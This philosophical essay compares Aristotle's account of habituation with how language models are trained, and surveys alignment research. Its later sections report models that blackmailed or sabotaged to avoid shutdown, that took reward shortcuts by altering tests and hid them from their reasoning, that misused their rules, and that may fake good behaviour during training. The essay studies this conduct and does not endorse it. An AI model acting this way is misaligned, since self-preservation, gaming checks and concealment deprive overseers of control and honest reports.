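A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Billions of numbers, called parameters, determine those probabilities. In gradient-based training, a computer calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the model's errors or rewards, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the errors or increase the rewards.

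Developers start with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next word in an enormous amount of text, and each nudge makes the word that really came next more likely. They then fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which are examples of the answers they want. The nudges work in the same way, but the text is now a good answer. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores them. The score is the reward. The basic rule for this last stage is the policy-gradient update:

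change in parameters = learning rate × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the act

The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise the act's log probability fastest. A positive reward moves the parameters in that direction, which makes the act more likely next time, and a negative reward does the reverse. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

A hypothetical model has two parameters. A user asks it where a quotation comes from, and it can either admit it doesn't know or invent a source. Each parameter is a score for one of these acts, and their probabilities depend on the difference between the scores. Both scores start at 0, so the acts are equally likely. The model admits it doesn't know, and a grader gives it a reward of 1.

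With two acts, the gradient for the chosen act's score is one minus that act's probability, which here is 0.50, and the gradient for the other score is −0.50. If the learning rate is 1, the scores become 0.50 and −0.50, and the probability of admitting ignorance rises to 0.73. A second reward for the same act raises it to 0.82.

| | Score for admitting | Score for inventing | Probability of admitting |
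|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After one reward | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.73 |
| After two rewards | 0.77 | −0.77 | 0.82 |

This calculation uses the act the model produced, that act's probability and its score, but no reason why admitting ignorance is better than making something up. If the grader had preferred invented sources, the same arithmetic would have made inventing them 82% likely after two rewards.

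The rule also uses reward and punishment in the same way. At the start, a penalty of 1 for inventing a source would have changed both scores exactly as the reward for honesty did. Burnyeat and Curzer disagree about whether pleasure or pain motivates the learner, but the formula distinguishes reward from punishment only by sign.

### The rule and the learner

The update rule fits the mechanical reading very well, even in the extreme form that hardly anyone defends. But this doesn't show that the learner is mindless, because a rule for how connections between brain cells strengthen wouldn't include reasons either, and it could still be true of a girl learning geometry. To find out whether training resembles drill, we also have to look at what the rule changes.

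The tiny model contains only two scores. A pretrained language model contains much more, because it is hard to predict what people write without learning what they praise and blame. *Does Anthropic's Constitution really capture virtue ethics?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that recent models already have a concept of virtue distinct from mere moral correctness.

Models also appear to represent things as better or worse. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and found a direction in the models' internal activity that predicted their choices. In one model, Gemma-3-27B, they pushed the activity for one task up along this direction and the activity for the other down, which moved the probability of choosing a task from about 1% to about 99%. When they prompted the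 model to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored higher than harmless ones along the same direction. The direction therefore seems to represent what the current character favours rather than a fixed feature of the tasks.

A language model also differs from the tiny model in that its parameters are shared. The tiny model's score for admitting ignorance was used only for that act, whereas the same parameters in a language model help to produce nearly every answer, so a reward for one act can change many others. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates. The model learned to betray its partner, and it also became more selfish in other tests, including one in which a player decides how to divide a sum of money.

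Emergent misalignment is a more alarming version of this. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), nobody has established why the effects of such narrow training spread so widely. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

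A model's state before narrow fine-tuning seems to matter. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on a set of test questions before this training, and from it could predict how well aligned the answers would be afterwards. Curzer's Egbert has the opposite problem from emergent misalignment, since his generosity to beggars doesn't spread to his colleagues.

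### Whether the training is intelligent or only its material

The concepts a model already has affect what it learns from a reward, so one could conclude that the training is intelligent. One could also compare the model to a piece of oak. The grain affects how the wood splits, but the wood exercises no judgement, and the carpenter's blow is the same as it would be on pine.

The comparison with oak gains support from the view that post-training mostly selects from what pretraining has formed. *Building morally serious intelligence*, another LessWrong essay, explains this view, which Anthropic has put forward. On this view, a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and later training picks one out and sharpens it. If so, a reward for honesty would make the honest characters the model can already play more likely to appear, rather than teach it what honesty is.

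But the comparison with oak is incomplete, because the gradient depends on the internal activity that produced the answer. Suppose a model admits ignorance partly because it represents inventing a source as dishonest. The update can then strengthen the connection between that representation and what the model does. If the model admits ignorance only because questions of that form usually get that answer, the update will probably strengthen a much shallower connection. The reward is 1 in both cases, so the difference comes from the learner. Similarly, two girls may learn different things from the same smile if one watches the boy's face and the other watches only her father's.

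This makes a language model's training cognitive, in that it can work through how the model represents a situation, but not yet rational, because a concept can affect how a lesson generalizes without the model using it as a reason. Models that write out their reasoning before answering come closer to what Sherman describes, because the reward also reinforces their reasoning. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, it reinforces a bad argument that reaches the right answer as much as a good one.

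So the training of today's models involves intelligence, although the formula makes it look mindless. The formula doesn't require this intelligence, since the same rule would also train the tiny model.

### Repetition

Training and habituation both rely on repetition, and both can go on too long. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models learned their narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Extra training made Adams's rats less sensitive to what the lever was for, whereas in the models it changed behaviour outside the task.

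The repetition in training doesn't favour either reading of Aristotle, because pianists also repeat things when they practise. The table shows that a model's update steps shrink as it improves, but the training rule determines this change, whereas a good pianist adjusts her practice herself.

### Pleasure and pain

A reward is a number in a formula, and the formula does not require the model to register it as good. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, tested whether models nevertheless do something like this. They trained language models to move through a maze made of emoji chosen to have no emotional associations. Reaching a ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index earned a penalty, and reaching a receipt earned neither.

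They then compared the models' internal activity on moves that led to the ruler with their activity on moves that led to the card index. This gave them one direction for reward and one for punishment, which were almost exactly opposite. The punishment direction made words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it aligned with the models' representations of negative emotions. When the researchers pushed a model's activity along it, the model described its own state more negatively, refused more requests, expressed more uncertainty and kept going back on its own reasoning. The reward direction had the opposite effects. It was also more active when models answered questions in mathematics and other subjects correctly than when they answered incorrectly.

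The results held when the researchers swapped the emoji that earned rewards and penalties, so they don't depend on the emoji themselves. Most surprisingly, the directions had similar effects on models that had never seen the maze, including models that had only been through pretraining. Han and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning uses an existing representation of how well things are going for the model's goals, which they call functional welfare, but they don't claim that the model feels anything.

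This is the closest match to the mechanical reading outside the formula. Corcilius thinks that habituation redirects a capacity for pleasure and pain that animals have from birth, and training here seems to use a good-or-bad direction that was already there. This also resembles Moss's view that pleasure works by making things appear good. In VII.12, Aristotle describes pleasure as the unimpeded activity of a natural state, which is not far from an estimate that things are going well, though he means the activity of a living thing.

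However, the effects largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples, so they don't depend on rewarding the model for its own moves. In his summary of the work and replies to readers, Han allows that functional welfare may be only part of what reward acts on. He also doubts that the trained models like the ruler outside the maze, though the team didn't study this rigorously. If he is right, the models learned to reach the ruler without coming to like it, whereas Burnyeat's learner is supposed to come to enjoy fairness itself.

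Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a related signal in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. They trained 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", to the other words on a list. The signal was strongest for the preferred word in 21% of trials before this training and in 36% after it. When the researchers told some of these models to use their preferred word to name parts of a computer program, the models explained their code less. They also explained it less when the researchers turned the signal up directly.

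The training gave the word a good standing it didn't deserve, and this affected unrelated work, as if a carpenter whose father had praised him for saying "grapefruit" measured his wood less carefully whenever he said it. But raising the signal for a word in the user's list didn't make the model choose that word more often. The signal therefore seems to reflect confidence in what the model is already doing, not attraction to the word. For Aristotle, pleasure both accompanies an activity and draws people towards it.

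It isn't clear how much of this evaluation comes from reinforcement learning. Slides for the talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* suggest that the preferences Gilg and colleagues found come more from the model's simulation of a character than from reinforcement learning. A child, by contrast, can feel pleasure without having read about people who feel it.

### Listening to reasons

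A model can respond to a reason without further training. If a user explains that she is writing for ten-year-olds, the model will usually simplify its answer. But its parameters stay the same, and she will have to tell it again in a new conversation unless its developers have given it a way to store notes. This is like taking a friend's advice once, which Aristotle wouldn't count as acquiring a state of character.

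Training can make such effects last, but the reasons have to enter the training somehow. *Constitutional AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that a pretrained model may know "on an intellectual level" why racism is bad without this affecting its behaviour. In the method the essay is named after, developers have a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using written principles, then train it on the results. The essay compares this to cognitive behavioural therapy and says it connects the model's knowledge of ethics to its motivation.

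Constitutional training looks a lot like the obedient desire of Nicomachean Ethics I.13, with the model's knowledge in the place of reason and its trained behaviour in the place of desire. But the likeness is limited. In Aristotle's temperate person, reason persuades desire from day to day, whereas in constitutional training the developers decide when the model's knowledge influences its behaviour. The update that makes this influence last still contains no reasons. The principles can affect which answers the model learns from, but they reach the update rule only as better examples or higher scores.

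### Discovery through one's own action

Fine-tuning on demonstrations is rather like watching someone else act well. In reinforcement learning the model has to act first, which fits Aristotle's claim that people become just by doing just things. It also seems to fit Hampson's suggestion that a learner discovers by acting something she couldn't learn by watching.

A model may get much less from acting than a child does, though. The boy whose teacher sent him to sit with a crying classmate found out what it is like when someone is glad he came. A model that writes a kind reply in training may get only a score of 1, which contains no information about the person it was kind to. Models that carry out long tasks get more, because they see an error message or a user's response along the way and can change course before any reward arrives. Even so, fine-tuning on examples had largely the same effects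 in the emoji maze, which suggests that learning from its own acts makes less difference to a model than Hampson thinks it makes to a child.

### Growth into judgement

Models have become much better at moral questions than researchers expected a few years ago. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, by a researcher who worked on the subject in 2019, reports that even minimal moral competence seemed hopeless then, and that this changed once developers began training models to follow instructions. This looks like an encouraging example for the mechanical reader, who has always found it hard to explain how judgement could grow out of training.

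A language model learns in the opposite order from a child. Aristotle wants parents to train desire before intellect, but a model can produce an argument about fairness from any standpoint before developers have done much to settle how it will act. Aristotle describes something similar in people in VII.3, where he says that students who have just begun a subject can string its phrases together but don't yet know it, because it has to grow into them, and that takes time. Developers therefore have to connect an existing ability to reason with what the model does, so they don't face Peters's paradox in its usual form.

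It is also hard to tell whether a model has acquired judgement or only the right answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, object that tests of models' moral competence focus on whether their verdicts match human ones. Aristotle makes a similar point about just acts in II.4. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, reads the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude as an attempt to cultivate practical wisdom, because it relies mostly on good judgement rather than fixed rules. He adds that no one knows how to train practical wisdom.

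### The case for the analogy

Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, were among the earlier defenders of the comparison. They argue that virtue ethics suits machine learning better than other moral theories do, because learning from experience is central to both. They suggest that a machine could get its moral rewards from people's reactions, from reflecting on its own past acts, and from observing good examples. This account includes more than the formula alone and is compatible with most of what Sherman wants.

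Berberich and Diepold's main argument is that machine learning improves performance through experience, that people improve their virtues through experience, and that we can treat virtuous action as the performance to improve. The last step is the weak one, since for Aristotle a good result is enough in the crafts but not in virtue. Berberich and Diepold can accept this because they ask only whether a machine would behave as a moral person does, not whether it would be truly moral. But that limits their analogy to good behaviour and leaves out good character.

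Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, try to get closer to character. They define virtues as dispositions that persist when incentives, partners or circumstances change, and they propose to test for virtues by changing these conditions. One method they discuss starts from a template of virtuous behaviour. Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) also favour this method in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*. The agent maximises its expected reward minus a penalty, λL, where L measures how far its choices stray from the template and λ sets the penalty's weight. If λ is large, an agent playing an immigration officer in a simple game will choose the honest act about as often as in the template, even when dishonesty would earn more reward.

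The proposed tests are good, and resemble the test of changing the incentives while keeping the act just. The template is less Aristotelian. If it sets only how often to be honest, an officer who follows it closely learns to tell the truth at a certain rate, such as nine times in ten, which isn't the same as being honest. Ghasemi and Crowley also wonder whether reinforcement learning can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single number. They prefer to keep a separate reward for each value, so that conflicts between values stay visible.

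*Does Anthropic's Constitution really capture virtue ethics?* argues that constitutional training should cultivate character instead of judging a model's acts against a long list of principles. It proposes one overall score for how closely the model's behaviour resembles that of an ideally virtuous person. The complaint about lists is fair, but the proposed score still measures behaviour, so a model could learn to score well without sharing any of the virtuous person's reasons.

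### The case against it

In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that training could give an AI good habits. They think it would be like a nice teenager, who wants to do the right thing but can't always tell what it is. Full virtue needs practical wisdom, which they take to be an ability to judge particular situations that no rule or set of examples can capture. They conclude that a trained model can't be wise, because it can act only on rules or on patterns drawn from its examples. It couldn't, for instance, decide non-arbitrarily whether honesty or kindness matters more on a given occasion.

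Some of Groff and Symons's evidence is out of date, such as their claim that judging what counts as a conspiracy theory is too subtle for a language model. Their in-principle argument doesn't depend on that evidence, but they move quickly from how a model learned to what it can do. A person's judgement also develops from a limited number of cases, and nobody concludes that she can only repeat them. Groff and Symons could reply that human practical wisdom doesn't come down to regular patterns at any level, and they acknowledge that their view requires a metaphysics on which this is true. Readers who don't share that metaphysics have less reason to accept their conclusion.

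They concede that a machine could have the habits of a nice teenager because they think habituated responses are regular, like muscle memory. That is a mechanical reading of habituation. If Burnyeat or Sherman is right, a nice teenager already enjoys fairness or notices what an occasion calls for, and a machine would need much more than regular responses to be like her.

In *Artificial moral characters*, Noller (2026) accepts that constitutionally trained models behave in stable ways that follow norms, but denies that this amounts to virtue or character, which he says require a body, feelings and practical judgement. This is convincing for temperance, because a model has no appetite for food to moderate, but it is less obvious that honesty needs a body.

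Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, sets similar conditions but thinks a future machine could meet them. The machine would need something at stake in its own continued operation, a history that changes how it responds, and a model of itself that ties its values together. Requiring a history seems right if it means that past acts must leave a lasting mark, although training already leaves marks of a sort in the parameters. Zare also wants the machine to register past events as its own. That may ask too much, since a person can be fair without remembering any of the occasions on which she learned to be.

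Zare's most useful point is that habituation and reinforcement learning both change the learner internally, not just her behaviour. They differ in what the learning signal tracks and in how the resulting dispositions carry over to new situations. A model that learns from people's approval may learn to flatter them, because flattery often earns approval. Children learn this too, but a father who notices that his daughter shares her truck only when he is looking can stop rewarding it with a smile. A grader who sees only the model's answer can't tell from it whether the model is just seeking approval.

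## Experiments on training models with and without reasons

Developers can also train a model on answers that show a good act and explain the reasons for it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes. They were trying to correct a fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads in a company's emails that a man called Kyle is about to decommission it and is having an affair. It can then threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the decommissioning.

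### Refusing with few reasons or many

Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of situations in which a model has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a rival AI's work. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted the temptation. In tests for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, its average rate of misconduct fell from 22% to 15%, a small improvement given that the training situations were almost the same as those in the tests.

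They then changed how they produced the transcripts by giving the model an extra instruction before it responded, such as to oppose deception and think carefully about the role of AI agents in the world. They deleted this instruction before training on the response. The model resisted temptation in these transcripts too, but its responses included more about its values and obligations. Training on the best set reduced misconduct to about 3%. When they increased the training text from about 30 million to about 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), misconduct fell to about 1%.

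The plainer refusals also contained some reasons. In one that Kutasov and colleagues print, a model that assesses damage to fishing boats refuses to sabotage a competitor because this would compromise its integrity. In their example from the better set, the model also explains why the test it faces is unfair, points out that changing the data would falsify records, and looks for a proper way to object. Models that choose blackmail give reasons too, and one argues that its goal is to serve American interests and that it couldn't do so after a shutdown. The experiment therefore compares thin reasons with fuller and better ones, rather than reasons with none. It is still good evidence that two sets of examples can show the same act and teach very different amounts.

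### Advising other people

Training a model on near-copies of a test may teach it little more than how to pass that test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such copies, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic didn't train in this way.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore tried conversations in which the user faces the dilemma. In one of them, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences do more without human approval, because attacks move faster than the staff can. The model declines to name a threshold, because people who know the grid should choose it. It explains why they first need to understand what caused an earlier outage, and suggests automating the responses that are easiest to reverse. Three million tokens of advice like this improved Sonnet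 4's behaviour as much as about 85 million tokens of near-copies. The model that learned from advice also did better overall on a broader set of automated tests.

The researchers then left out steps in preparing the advice. Normally, Claude rewrote each user's message to improve it. Without this step, misconduct was 2%, too small a difference to mean much. Claude also rewrote each answer using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than before training. The model that wrote the unrevised answers already had instructions to follow the constitution, so an ethical tone doesn't seem to be enough. But rewriting could make advice sounder as well as better explained, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

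Neither reading of Aristotle would lead us to expect advice to work so well. A mechanical reader would expect practice at resisting temptation to work better than talking about someone else's temptation. Sherman might like the attention to particular cases, but Aristotle says in II.4 that people who take refuge in argument instead of acting are like patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then do nothing he prescribes. But a language model acts by producing text, and giving advice is one of the main things it does, so talking about the right act and doing it are more alike for a model than for a person.

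### Learning the why before the practice

Burnyeat and Harley both think a learner first knows which acts are noble and only later understands why. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) reversed this order. They trained a model on documents about how it should behave and why, after pretraining but before showing it any demonstrations.

In the simplest experiment, two copies of a small model were trained on documents that gave different explanations for the same taste in cheese. In one set of documents, the model preferred cream cheese to Brie, among other such preferences, because it valued things that people can easily afford. In the other, it had these preferences because it valued American culture. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the affordability copy preferred cheaper things in areas such as art, transport and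 fashion, while the America copy took more pro-American positions on political questions. Copies trained only on the documents generalised less well.

Since the cheese conversations were the same, the difference must come from what each copy had learned beforehand. Li and colleagues controlled that earlier learning, whereas if two girls learn different things from the same smile, we have to guess what each was attending to. If children are at all similar, Grant's explanation of how repeated acts produce a state of character must be incomplete, because it doesn't mention what the person thinks about those acts.

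Li and colleagues also tried their method on a test much like the one with Kyle. A model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The models first trained on documents that explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't trust the thought that the end justifies the means. The documents also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The models then trained on conversations in which they answered a single message well. Misconduct fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. When the models trained only on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, the figures were 48% and 14%.

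Training on the documents and conversations together worked better than training on either alone, though conversations with written reasoning came fairly close in Qwen3-32B. This fits Aristotle's view that explanations achieve little without practice. The experiments reverse his order, in which practice comes before explanation, but only partly. Pretraining includes many descriptions of fair and unfair acts, so the model already has examples to which the later explanation can apply, unlike a four-year-old hearing a lecture on impermanence.

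What a model learns in pretraining can also do harm. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude learned from science fiction how an AI behaves when threatened, and fell back on this where its safety training had gaps. In one test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. To counter this, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories that show AIs behaving admirably and describe what the characters think and feel. Training on one large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

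Aristotle thought that people take to whatever they meet first, which would give the bad stories an advantage, since these models were trained on them first. The good stories still helped. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which feature of those stories mattered, though, and think that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

### Whether explanations only add information

A mechanical reader can accept these results without accepting that any model grasped a reason. Developers train the explanations into a model with the same kind of update as the acts, and perhaps the explanations just carry more information about the pattern the developers want. A model could prefer cream cheese to Brie because it likes cheap things, American things or mild cheese, and one sentence about affordability settles which. Li and colleagues say something similar, since they think demonstrations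 often leave the intended pattern unclear. The reasons in the cheese documents are also rather thin. If a model likes cheap cheese because it likes cheap things, we have learned about a more general preference but not what is good about it.

If only information matters, extra rules might help as much as explanations do. Li and colleagues compared three sets of guidance built around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one added explanations, and one added enough detailed subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. Both additions reduced misconduct, which supports the view that reasons work by adding information. But they were not equally effective against what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify doing harm.

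| Policy misuse | Rules only | Rules and subrules | Rules and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The difference between subrules and explanations is large in the first model and small in the second. It makes sense that explanations would help with this fault in particular. A girl who knows only that everyone gets a turn may argue that the rule entitles her to snatch the truck from a baby. She would find this harder to argue if she also knew what turns are for.

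The mechanical reader could reply that the purpose of a rule is information too, and often the most useful kind. This seems right, but it makes his explanation less deflationary than it first sounds. From "He's been waiting", the girl also learns which feature of the situation matters. If she can pick out that feature in new situations and act on it, she has gained much of what Sherman wanted. But she might still treat the boy's waiting only as a sign that her father will approve of sharing, rather than as a reason in itself to share.

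Varying the amount of practice also produced results that partly support the information view. Li and colleagues trained models on between 1,250 and 80,000 conversations. At every number of conversations, models did better if they had also read the documents, and they needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to do as well as models that hadn't. But in Qwen3-32B, enough conversations with written reasoning brought misconduct close to zero even without the documents, so enough examples can apparently make up for a missing explanation. However, these examples contained reasoning, so they don't show what practice without reasons could achieve. We also can't tell from this test which method is better once both bring misconduct close to zero.

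Plato's case of the borrowed weapons suggests a sharper test. Suppose a model has learned not to read employees' private messages, and the reason is to protect their privacy. An employee asks it to search her own messages for an address she has lost. A model that has learned only the pattern might refuse, but one that uses the reason should help her.

### Learners who recite

Even a model that explains itself well may not understand what it says. In VII.3, Aristotle tries to explain how weak-willed people can say the right thing while doing wrong. He compares them to beginners who string phrases together and to drunk people who recite verses by the philosopher Empedocles, and concludes that we should take them to be speaking as actors do on stage.

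In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) make a similar charge against language models, accusing them of "moral ventriloquism". They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including Kohlberg's story about Heinz and the drug, and used other models to sort more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's stages. Of these answers, 86% were placed in the two highest stages, compared with about 20% for people. Larger models scored only slightly higher than small ones, and asking a model to reason step by step made no reliable difference. In a few models, the choice seemed to fit a lower stage than the argument for it.

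This evidence is weaker than the label suggests. Kasat and colleagues admit that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers reward, so the scores may reflect that resemblance. They also find it suspicious that each model reasons at much the same stage whatever the dilemma. But a wise person might appeal to principles in judging both a stolen drug and a broken promise, and would get the same score for quite different answers. A mismatch between argument and choice would be more worrying. However, Kohlberg's stages rank reasons, so it isn't clear how a choice could belong to a low stage, and in most of the models arguments and choices largely agreed.

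In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025) give a different reason for doubt. They argue that fine-tuning improves moral reasoning in much the same way as it improves performance on tasks about the meanings of words. Because moral points in real conversations also depend on context and on what people imply, they expect such training to generalise poorly. The models that stopped blackmailing people after learning from advising users are a fairly good counterexample, though they are evidence of better conduct, not of a better grasp of conversation.

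Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. They found that models which remembered it better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and resorted to blackmail less, so the models were probably doing more than reciting. But the models answered questions about what Claude thinks differently from questions about what "you" think, although Claude was the character they were meant to be. Similarly, a student can explain what Aristotle thinks about temperance without being temperate.

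The LessWrong essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* argues that a model may be able to explain what an act would lead to, yet this knowledge may not constrain it when it acts, especially after a long effort to get past some obstacle. This is close to Aristotle's view of weak-willed people, who have knowledge but aren't using it. Questions about ethics are therefore a poor test of whether training has worked. The test with Kyle is better because it gives the model a chance to act.

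### Training on written reasoning

The advice experiment used examples that paired good reasons with good conduct, but training can also separate the two. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage about this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed how the model took shortcuts in an existing small training run that wasn't part of any released model. A shortcut here means getting a reward without really doing the task, for example by changing the tests a program has to pass.

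During the run, words connected with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start and 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the training process, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

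A father would get a similar result if he scolded his daughter whenever she said "I'm keeping the truck" but not when she kept it. She would soon stop saying it. In Google's run, the shortcuts presumably still earned rewards, so the pressure on the model's reasoning changed what it wrote about them but didn't remove its incentive to take them. The run is consistent with the experiments in which reasons improved conduct, but it shows that the connection between a model's reasons and its acts depends on how developers train it, so a model that never mentions a bad motive may have learned only to leave it out.

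### A model that considers its own training

In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) reviewed tests of the language model GLM-5.3 at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Although nothing in the tests mentioned training, the model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on what it did, and that a bad act now could make similar acts more likely later. It also considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future, and took this into account in deciding what to do.

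Aristotle would recognise this line of thought. In III.5 he says that only a thoroughly senseless person could fail to know that states of character come from the corresponding activities. He uses this to argue that people are responsible for becoming unjust or self-indulgent. In II.9 he expects adults to use the same knowledge to correct their own faults. A dog that waits for its food isn't trying to avoid becoming greedy, and a passively conditioned learner wouldn't reason this way either.

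The training is still mechanical. The update rule doesn't depend on why a model acted, so the model's thoughts about training can affect what it learns only through what it writes and does. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to work out what earns a reward. OpenAI has observed something similar. By the end of such training, its models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about tests that researchers couldn't easily tell whether a model thought it was in training. If the guess is right, an update rule that doesn't use reasons has helped to produce models that reason about how it will change them. But the GLM-5.3 transcripts come from tests, not from its training, so they don't show that this reasoning ever affected what it learned.

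Højmark and Newman worry that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals, behaving well during training so that training doesn't change those goals. GLM-5.3 seemed to believe its developers wanted the goals it was protecting. A boy who grew up among bullies might similarly be polite to a new teacher all year so that she stops watching him. On Hampson's account, being polite could still change the boy if he discovers that he likes being on good terms with people. But if he thinks only about what the teacher will notice, he may mostly be practising deception. Training changes a model's parameters whatever its motive, and rewarding polite answers that come from such a plan could strengthen the planning as well as the politeness.
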